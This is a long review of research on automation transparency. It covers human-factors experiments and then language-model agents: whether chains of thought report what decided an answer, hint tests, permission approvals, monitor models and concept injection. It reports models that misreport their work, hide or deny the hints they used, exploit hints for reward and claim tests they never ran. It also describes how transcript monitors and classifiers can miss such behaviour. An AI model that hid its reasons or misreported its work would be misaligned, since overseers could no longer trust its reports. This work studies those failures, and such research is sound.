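Much of this work uses a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014, called Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, or SAT. In human-factors research, "situation awareness" means perceiving what is around you, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe three levels of information that a system should give to support this:

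- **Level 1:** its current state, goals and plans
- **Level 2:** its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain it is

These levels closely match the questions that pilots asked about cockpit automation. Chen and colleagues illustrate why the second level matters with an agent that displays the three constraints behind its plan. An operator who has read an intelligence report may know that one constraint no longer matters, and can tell the agent to ignore it. Without the display, the operator might not realise that the plan could be better.

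### The convoy experiment

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested the second level. They recruited 76 people through the University of Central Florida, and 60 completed the experiment. The average age of those 60 was 21. After about an hour and a half of training, each participant directed a convoy of their own vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone through a simulated town.

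A program called RoboLeader suggested six route changes in each of three half-hour missions, four of them right and two wrong. Participants could catch the wrong ones by using a map with icons for possible hazards and text messages from a commander about whether there was activity in the area. They also had to watch camera feeds for enemies, answer the commander's questions and disregard messages meant for other units.

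Three groups of 20 saw different versions of RoboLeader's messages. The first group saw only the suggestion. The second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third saw the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour. The table converts the errors that Wright and colleagues counted into correct answers:

| Average per person | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age |
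|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (out of 12) | 11.15 | 10.90 | 11.25 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected (out of 6) | 2.75 | 4.86 | 3.35 |
| Decision time (seconds) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Mental demand (out of 100) | 74.8 | 79.8 | 72.5 |
| Time pressure (out of 100) | 55.5 | 61.8 | 45.8 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Usability (8 to 56) | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.8 |

All three groups accepted nearly all the good advice, but they differed in how they handled bad advice. People who saw no reasons rejected 46% of the wrong suggestions, and six of the 20 accepted every one. A short reason raised the rejection rate to 81%, probably because it gave people something specific to check against the map and the commander's messages.

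Adding the age of the information lowered the rate to 56%. Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra information was ambiguous and began to overwhelm people. Ambiguity seems the better explanation, because an hour-old report of fog may no longer be true and the message did not help people decide. If this group had felt overwhelmed, they would probably have reported more time pressure than the second group, but they reported less.

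Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, whether measured by questionnaire or by pupil size and eye movements. However, the simulation, unlike a real convoy, paused while participants decided whether to accept a suggestion, so thinking about the reason took no time away from watching the cameras.

The group that made the best decisions gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for trust and usability. That group's usability rating was significantly lower than those of both other groups, and its trust rating was significantly lower than that of the group who also saw the age of the information. A developer who chose among the three versions based on user ratings would have rejected the one that led to the best decisions.

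In a second experiment, participants also saw the hazards on the alternative route. Reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions, so the large benefit in the first experiment may have come partly from how little else participants knew about the routes. Among those who saw reasons, people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency did worse than the others. According to Chen and colleagues, the reasons seemed to hurt these participants more than they helped anyone.

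### How well the model has held up

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested all three SAT levels. A simulated agent suggested plans for several unmanned vehicles, and college students decided which to carry out. According to a summary by Chen and colleagues, students accepted correct recommendations and rejected incorrect ones most reliably when they saw all three levels. The extra information did not slow them down or increase their workload, and they trusted the agent more.

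Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and showed uncertainty separately. Performance was again highest with the most information, but this time people took significantly longer to respond. In an experiment on classifying targets, Helldin and colleagues also found better performance and more trust, but slower decisions and a higher workload.

Another Army experiment tested how well people understood a robot that carried a squad's supplies. Participants monitored the robot while watching for threats, and answered questions about what it was doing and would do next. They understood its reasons and predicted its behaviour best when the display covered all three levels, but the amount of information explained only about 6% of the variation in their scores. Adding the robot's uncertainty did not help further, though it had in the study by Stowers and colleagues.

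Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed this evidence for the nuclear industry and concluded that it did not validate the model. They found that the results on performance and trust were the strongest but still inconsistent, and that those on workload and situation awareness were weak. They also found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays, so two experiments on "level 2" might not test the same thing. The convoy experiment has a similar problem. It did not test level 3, because its third group saw more detail about RoboLeader's reasons rather than its expectations.

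Few controlled experiments have been done. A systematic search by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), reported in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found 17 relevant to safety-critical work. A later paper, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, summarises the field more favourably than Skraaning and colleagues do. It reports that transparency usually helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and that in most studies it shortened decision times or left them unchanged. But some studies found no benefit, and in at least one, transparency made people less accurate because it biased them towards agreeing with the automation.

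Designers from Davis to the CoBots group had let listeners set the level of detail. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested whether this helps people use automation accurately. They found that greater transparency improved accuracy, but letting people choose the level was no better than a fixed level. Operators may know which display is more comfortable without knowing which leads to better decisions, as the convoy ratings also suggest.

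### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

College students with an hour or two of training may need different information from professionals. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant.

The first two experiments concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers and interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions hold). Crews performed better when the displays showed what this automation was doing. In the third experiment, a program carried out the steps of operating procedures and separate displays showed its activity, but crews performed no better with these displays.

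Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warned designers against assuming that what works for components also works for "agent-oriented" automation, which carries out a sequence of actions for the operator. The SAT model is meant for this kind of system. The results may have differed because a valve's state can appear beside the valve on a diagram the crew is already reading, while an agent's display is one more thing to look at. But the third experiment differed from the others in both the type of automation and how the displays presented it, so either could explain the different result.

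### Pilots who checked less

NASA was developing a program called the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner to help a person on the ground find emergency landing sites for several airliners at once. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to play this role. In each of six scenarios, a pilot had to divert six aircraft under time pressure, using the planner's recommendations.

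Each pilot used three versions of the display. The basic version gave the recommended airport and runway, the type of approach and the distance. The second added the probability of landing successfully on the first attempt. The third also gave the reasons for that figure, such as conditions along the route or at the runway. In all three, pilots could look up the weather reports and airport charts themselves.

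In every scenario, three of the aircraft had a low-risk option, with at least an 80% chance of landing at the first attempt. The best option for the other three had a chance of only 40% to 65%. Sadler and colleagues recorded how often pilots looked into airports other than the one recommended:

| | Basic | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
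| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Pilots also checked the data behind the recommendation less often with the other two displays, only 28% to 44% of the time, compared with about 62% to 65% with the basic display. These changes in behaviour came almost entirely from showing the probability. Adding the reasons hardly changed what pilots checked, although they trusted the planner most when the reasons were on the screen.

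The abstract also reports that pilots agreed with the planner more often as transparency increased, but the paper's statistical test found no significant effect. Pilots followed most recommendations with every display, at average rates between 73% and 95%.

Checking less can be an improvement, since pilots who spent less time on the low-risk aircraft had more time for the others, a sensible approach under pressure. But the planner always recommended the best option according to its own calculation of risk, and the experiment contained no planted errors for pilots to find. The experiment could therefore show that pilots relied on the planner more, but not whether they relied on it too much. The convoy experiment could measure over-reliance because a third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong.

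### How many reasons, and how much detail

*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) studied how to word explanations for people who supervise autonomous underwater vehicles. It separately varied how many possible reasons an explanation gave and how much detail it gave about each.

The participants were 21 people who worked with software for these vehicles, including operators and engineers. They watched three videos of a mission in which an operator questioned the system by text chat. In one exchange, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. Seven people saw each version of the answers:

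| Version | Sample answer | Own understanding (out of 7) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | It may be getting a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve the data, or moving to its safe depth of 5 metres | 5.31 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | It is getting a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve the data | 5.00 | 68% |
| Several terse reasons | It may be getting a GPS fix, or moving to its safe depth | 5.86 | 72% |

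People who saw several terse reasons rated their own understanding significantly higher than the others. They also gave the highest ratings for satisfaction and for whether the explanations were worth reading, but neither those differences nor the differences in trust were significant. The study did not test participants' understanding or have them supervise a vehicle, so the understanding ratings show only how well people thought they understood.

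One video shows the risk of giving a single reason. As more data arrived, the system revised its estimate of the most likely cause. To people who had seen only one reason, it seemed to switch explanations, while the others had already seen the alternative. But by the last video, the people who saw one detailed reason gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work. Detail might therefore be more useful over a longer mission than it first seemed.

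Terse answers also suited this audience, who had rated their knowledge of how the vehicles work at 6.2 out of 7 on average before watching the videos. An earlier study of song recommendations, by Kulesza and colleagues, found that ordinary users did best with explanations that were both complete and detailed.

The explanations came from an expert's commentary, not from the software that controlled the vehicle. The expert watched videos of missions and described aloud why the vehicle was behaving as it was, and the researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree. During a mission, the system compared the tree with the vehicle's status and history and attached a high, medium or low confidence to each possible reason. Like Rex, it reconstructed an explanation from separate knowledge, but unlike Rex, it showed that it was inferring the cause. Listing two possible reasons with medium confidence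 is more honest than picking one, and easier to follow when the evidence changes.

### Before, during or after the task

Automation is supposed to free the operator's attention, but reading an explanation takes some of it back. One response is to give explanations only before and after the task. While planning a mission, operators would learn how the system makes decisions, and in a debriefing afterwards they would go over particular decisions, as Debrief's pilots did. Lyons's model of what robots should communicate, in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, includes information that people need before, during or after an interaction.

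Some evidence supports not showing explanations during the task. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment in a nuclear simulator in which showing operators how the automation worked overloaded them and distracted them from their main tasks. Sadler and colleagues note that in an emergency, operators may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, and that reading the reasons could cause an unacceptable delay. The systems in these experiments showed at most a few lines at a time. A language-model agent can write several paragraphs about every step, so these concerns apply more strongly to it.

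Some automation works well without explaining anything. Electronic stability control, an example from Skraaning and colleagues, corrects a car's skid without informing the driver, who has no use for an explanation at that moment, and saves thousands of lives a year.

A debriefing comes too late if the operator needed to intervene. Boeing treated MCAS on the 737 MAX much like stability control, expecting it to work in the background and never need a pilot's help. Its designers had considered a warning light for an MCAS failure but later combined it with the indicator for another system, so pilots had no clear indication during the flight. The company also arranged to leave MCAS out of the flight manual and the pilots' training, so they had no explanation beforehand.

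Skraaning and colleagues think that visible automation would have helped these crews greatly, but they do not conclude that automation should never be silent. MCAS might have been safe to leave in the background if it had compared several sensors instead of relying on one. They want designers to use realistic tests with people, rather than cost or habit, to decide when automation should be visible.

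The convoy experiment supports a different reply, which is that some reasons do not exist until the task is under way. Nobody could have told participants during training that RoboLeader would later suggest a detour because of fog on a certain road. That reason took only a few words, and it helped people reject bad advice when they had to decide.

The general part of an explanation can be given in advance, though. An operator who already knows which factors a system weighs, and how, needs only the fact that decided the case at hand. The underwater-vehicle specialists could make do with terse reasons because they already knew what a GPS fix was for. The NASA pilots had less of this background. After the simulation, one pilot suggested, as an improvement, that the planner make its decisions by what was effectively the method it already used.

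## Language-model agents: does the written reasoning report what decided the answer?

RoboLeader's reasons were a few words on a screen that the experimenters had designed, whereas a language model writes its own reasons. A language model with tools such as a web browser or a command line is an agent that can work for hours without help. Before it answers or acts, a current model usually writes a chain of thought, in which it restates the problem, tries an approach, finds a mistake and tries another approach.

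A model's chain of thought looks like the self-report that earlier systems lacked. MYCIN's developers had to attach English phrases to the parts of every rule, and 3-Lisp could describe itself only in terms of code. A chain of thought is in ordinary language, discusses goals and reasons, and can cover any subject. Nobody has to write a second body of knowledge to produce it. But the way a model produces this text does not guarantee that it accurately reports what decided the answer.

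### Working and account in one text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, its neural network processes the question and everything written so far. A result on the third line can therefore affect the tenth, so the text can serve as the model's working, as written figures do for a person doing long division.

The network also has direct access to the question at every step, and most of its computation never appears as words. Something in the question can determine the answer before the network writes its steps, and those steps can then give other reasons for it. MYCIN translated the same rules it ran into English, but a language model has no such link between its computation and its sentences.

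Training does not ensure that the written reasoning reports what decided the answer either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the company's models to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outcomes over others. If good answers are rewarded, training favours text that helps the model reach them, whether or not the text reports what decided the answer. Models also learn from human writing, and people often misreport their own reasons, as the stocking shoppers did.

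*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal by Levy and colleagues to treat a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state" rather than as a message to a reader. On this view, it is like scratch paper. An operator can still learn from it, but it may leave out factors that affected the answer.

### The hint test

Researchers test whether a chain of thought leaves out a cause by adding a cause themselves:

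1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is C but isn't sure.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint as an influence.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, switches to the hinted answer on 40, and mentions the hint's influence in 10 of those. Its score is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The other 160 questions do not count, because the hint had no visible effect on the model's answers.

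How much a score means depends on the details of the test. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, on questions the model had answered correctly without them, so a switch to the hinted answer is unlikely to be an ordinary mistake. Its questions are open-ended because a model choosing from four options could reach the hinted answer by chance. A second language model then judges whether the first model's text acknowledges the hint.

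Debrief's reruns followed similar logic, but Debrief used them to write the explanation, whereas the hint test checks one the model has already written.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading features to the prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

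Those models had not gone through the later training that produces long chains of thought. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which have had that training. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mentioned the cue in 0% to 59% of the answers it had switched, depending on the type of cue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, did so in at most 7%.

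The comparison also suggested the opposite error, in which R1 reports an influence that the cue did not have. For the cue that R1 mentioned most often, only 63% of the answers in which it described the cue as an influence had switched. Some of the rest may be examples of this error, but a cue can also strengthen an answer that the model would have given anyway.

### From 25% to 90%

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the best-known version of the test. They used six types of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer in the question's metadata and information from an unethical source. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so an operator could not treat length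 as a sign of honesty.

Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning for correct answers made the chains of thought only slightly more faithful before the improvement levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from other work in which a reasoning model denied seeing any hints, writing "I don't see any hints in this question", and still gave the hinted answer.

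Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, apparently once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the runs that contained one. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

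The rise from 39% for DeepSeek-R1 to 90% for a later DeepSeek model is probably a real improvement, but its size is uncertain. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged a user's suggestion 53.9% of the time, but acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

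Even if the chain of thought mentions the hint in 90% of the answers that the hint changed, it omits the hint in one of every ten, and an operator cannot tell which ones.

Operators also tend to read the final answer rather than the working. A keyword search by Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the working. A keyword search also can't reliably distinguish an admission from a passing mention.

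Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, includes a score for this second gap. The card calls thinking "unfaithful" if it contains behaviour that would importantly surprise someone who had seen only the model's output. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. The score compares the thinking with the output, so a model could do well even if the real cause of its answer appeared in neither.

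### When the model needs the text

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it leaves out a hint. For example, a model might take a suggestion from the user, check it with a genuine calculation and report only the calculation. Every step it reports would still have contributed to the answer.

This is a fair objection to treating the hint score as a general measure of faithfulness, but it is less useful to the operator. In the cases that count, the model would have answered differently without the hint. If the hint was wrong, it is the cause the operator most needed to know about.

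A stronger reason for optimism is that the hint test covers a situation in which the model has little need to write anything down, since it can adopt a suggested answer without intermediate results. Suppose instead that an agent has to work out an account balance after 40 transactions, where each fee depends on the balance at that moment. The network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if the chain of transactions is long enough, it has to write down a balance and use it in the next step.

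A tester can check whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing a balance in it from £310 to £410 and letting the model continue. If the later balances change to match, the model was using the written figure; otherwise, it was not.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) similarly reports that answers depend more on the written steps when problems need more computation and when models have been trained in reasoning. Larger models without that training tend to reach answers without relying on the steps they write. Boppana and colleagues found that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on its answer.

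So an operator has more reason to trust the text on a long calculation than on a quick judgement. But the model needs to write out only the steps it cannot do internally. In the account example, the text might show every balance correctly and still not explain why the agent treated one payment as a refund. The steps that must be written out also differ between models. Lanham and colleagues shortened chains of thought and inserted mistakes into them, and found that reasoning seemed less faithful as models became larger and more capable, perhaps because the larger models could do more without writing.

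Developers can train models to do better on a particular test of faithfulness, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the gains may not carry over to other tests. Some tests change the text given to the model, as in the balance example. Others remove the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights and check whether the answer changes. A model can improve more on one kind of test than on the other.

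### What agents report about their own work

Few operators read the chain of thought of an agent that has worked for three hours. They read its final message, which describes what it did, whether the tests passed and what remains to be done. Mistakes in this message matter even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

The rates that developers publish vary enormously because they count different things:

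| What the developer counted | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final report clearly contradicts what the model did | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59% of training episodes |
| The same | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.18% of training episodes |
| Model uses a leaked answer without telling the user | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 70.1% |

All three figures are from Anthropic. The classifier behind the first two flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. If a deployed agent had the same 0.18% rate, an operator who read 100 reports a day would find a clear contradiction every five or six days.

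The 70.1% comes from coding tasks in which the files already contained the solution, for instance in a newer release of the same software. The agent did not have to bypass any technical barrier to use it. But a user who thinks the agent worked out the fix will overestimate the agent's ability and the strength of the evidence that the fix suits this case. The agent's report may contain no false sentences, so a test for contradictions would miss the problem.

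According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, the June card for Claude Fable 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. This comparison and the contradiction rates both suggest that newer models report their work more accurately, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test.

OpenAI found a similar trend on coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false claims about completed actions, checks or background work. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the models needed to search for information but had no working search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the unavailable tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products include against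 such behaviour.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A model's final reports can therefore become more accurate while its chain of thought becomes less informative.

In one of Anthropic's examples, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two strategies. In its notes on testing, the model wrote that "[i]n my runs v2 wins decisively", but it had run nothing and had no tool for running code. Anthropic's researchers found the case while studying the model's internal activity, though an operator could have refuted the claim from the session log alone.

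A program could make that check by comparing each action the agent claims to have taken with the recorded actions. It could not check the agent's stated reason for preferring the second strategy, because the log contains no independent record of that reason.

### Approving without reading

Many agents also ask for permission before they act. A programmer may see dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, often written as computer commands, whereas a physician using MYCIN saw one recommendation per patient.

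Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. They may still be reading them, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. To find out, the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring, and approving the command did not run it.

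Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected six that the classifier allowed, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the total from 937 to 943 and left 110 that neither caught.

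Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment and might have read more carefully if their own code had been at risk. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain except by habit or tiredness. Other figures from the company are consistent with this. For example, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

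The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A plan is closer to how people think about the task than a single command is, and the agent asks for approval once instead of a hundred times. People may reject a plan simply because they want something else, so the 39% does not measure how well they detect danger. But it does show that they engage with plans in a way they do not with single commands. This supports the view that both the level of abstraction and the number of requests affect whether people read the requests.

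When the classifier decides which actions to allow, the operator is notified of few individual actions. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach, but it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Kai, an engineer who runs three or four such sessions at once and checks in when necessary, but goes back to reviewing each item when the work affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

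### Condensing a long transcript

If nobody watches each action, someone has to condense the record afterwards. Usually the agent does this itself, which has the problems described above. Very long tasks add another problem, because the system may replace the older part of the transcript with a summary so that the agent can keep working. The agent's final report on the first hour may then rest on its earlier summary of that hour.

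Alternatively, a second model can read the transcript. OpenAI did this when it simulated how GPT-6 Astra would handle 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. A monitoring model gave each result a category and a severity from 0 to 4. It marked 34 at level 3 or above, few enough for a person to read in full. Another 13.62%, more than 7,000 transcripts, received level 1 or 2, which includes overstating confidence and overclaiming success. A person who wanted to know about this ordinary exaggeration would need a further summary.

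In Anthropic's pipeline, one model investigates transcripts that the company's monitoring has flagged, another groups the findings into patterns, and people review the groups. This is among the closest things to a tool for condensing agents' transcripts, but the company's researchers use it to look for misbehaviour, not to answer an operator's questions about a particular job.

A second reader avoids relying on the agent's own account, but it has weaknesses too. OpenAI's monitor judged behaviour partly from the chain of thought, so omissions there can lead to wrong judgements. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had written them. The difference is small, but it is a reason to avoid using the same model as both worker and reviewer.

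### Cars that write a reason before they steer

A *vision-language-action model* for driving takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes one or more sentences of reasoning, and then produces a path for the car to follow. The reasoning might be that the car will nudge right because a stopped truck is blocking the left of the lane. A path is easier to measure than most decisions, so researchers can test whether the stated reason affects the path and whether the two agree.

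Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text that the models had written and let them produce a new path from the same images. Any change of wording can disturb a model a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = movement of the path after the edit − movement after the paraphrase

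For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, a model from Nvidia, rewriting the decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than the paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, so the edit had about 19% of that effect. The table gives the results for three models on the same set of driving events:

| Edit to the reasoning | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
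|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 26% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 17% | 1% | 3% |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision | 1% | 3% | 18% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4% | 2% | 14% |

AutoVLA needs some text in that position, but the content matters less, whereas Alpamayo-1.5 responds mainly to the content. Manalu and colleagues call the link weak in both cases. This may slightly understate the link in Alpamayo-1.5, since blanking the cameras is an extreme change and a nudge around a truck should not move the path very far. Rewriting the decision in its text moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres on average, which is a lot within a traffic lane. But the measure records only how far the path moved, not whether the car did what the new text described.

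The researchers also checked, without changing the text, whether a stated left or right matched the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), which is about what chance would produce. The end of the path is a rough guide for small manoeuvres, since a car can nudge left around an obstacle on a road that bends right. This might explain some of the mismatches, but a driver or remote operator who relied on the word "left" from either Alpamayo model would still learn almost nothing about where the car would end up.

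In the two tests, Alpamayo-1.5's text affects its path but does not reliably describe it. AutoVLA's text usually agrees with its path, but changing the text barely changes the path. AutoVLA's text and path may both follow from something else, such as the driving instruction the model receives, so their agreement is not enough to show that the stated reason caused the manoeuvre.

For a third test, the researchers edited every camera frame to remove the object that the model had named, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasoning never described the missing object as still present, which is encouraging, but the path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but took roughly the same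 path as before.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no measurable influence of the reasoning on the same model, Alpamayo-1.5, whereas Manalu and colleagues found a moderate one. It supplied reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in a single scene, and the model produced nearly identical paths whenever it had its cameras or its record of recent motion. The two studies used different methods, and a reason that clashes sharply with the scene may affect a model less than a small edit to its own sentence. In both studies, the cameras mattered far more than the text.

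The way developers prepare the training data may contribute to this. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) starts from recorded drives and extracts what the car did, including up to six seconds after the moment being explained. Several vision-language models then propose reasons for the manoeuvre, and the system keeps the one they agree on most. These are reconstructive explanations, like Rex's story about the dam. Nobody asked the original driver for the reason, and a model trained on these examples learns to write reasons that fit a manoeuvre.

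Developers also train models so that the text and path agree. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists several systems that reward this agreement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes one such reward, which compares the probability the model assigns to its own path with and without the reasoning. The reward is positive if the text raises that probability, for example from 0.2 to 0.4, and zero if the text makes no difference. This encourages the model to connect the text with its path, but in a text such as "slowing down because the light is red", the words "slowing down" can earn the reward even if the stated reason is wrong.

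*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses a monitor to check, during the drive, whether the planned path follows the stated reasoning. This could usefully warn an operator when the car has written "left" but planned to go right. The monitor would not catch a car that brakes for a shadow but writes that it is braking for a pedestrian, because the text and the path agree. Catching that would take something like the object-removal test, in which people corrected each object's outline by hand and checked the edited images before rerunning the model.

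## Language models asked about their own internal states

An operator can also ask a model afterwards how it reached its answer. The reply is an *introspective report*, a language model's statement about its own internal state or computation. A 3-Lisp program could look up the state of its own interpreter because causal connection kept its self-description consistent with its behaviour. Nobody designed language models to do this, so researchers have to test whether training has produced a similar ability.

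### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum at about 92. Another finds only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

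When asked how it got its answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The first step partly matches the last-digit path, but the researchers had found that the model used an estimate instead of carrying the 1.

They got their account by building a stand-in for parts of the model. A network's activity is a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which people cannot interpret directly. The researchers trained a second network to re-express these numbers as *features*, patterns that tend to respond to something a person can name, such as adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They then traced which features had strengthened or weakened others as the model produced its answer.

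To check the trace, the researchers changed features in the original model. The feature for 6 plus 9 also helped the model predict the year 1995 in a journal citation, which required adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The stand-in matched the original model's output only about half the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. The trace therefore can't rule out that carrying happens elsewhere in the network, but it shows that the model's description left out a path that contributed to the answer.

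The likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had to develop its own internal method of adding. Its reply was a reconstructive explanation, like the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's volunteers gave for naming Tide.

### Planting a concept

One wrong report does not show that every report is wrong. To test whether a model can ever report its internal state, researchers need to know that state in advance. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this by putting a known pattern into the network, a method called concept injection:

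1. Record the model's activations when a user asks it to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtract the average for other words. The remainder is a pattern that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network and that they will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. Add the pattern to the activations at one layer of the network while the model reads the question and answers. On control trials, add nothing.
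4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought and identifies it, and the report comes before it has written the word. Otherwise, it could have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the models in public use gave a false alarm in 100 control trials, though an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result.

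In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything, then added that "[t]he ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Even successful reports often included details about how the thought felt, which Lindsey could not verify and suspected the model had made up.

The model also needed the warning in step 2. When the researchers asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the injection. The test without a warning is closer to an operator's situation, since an operator cannot warn a model about an influence nobody knows about.

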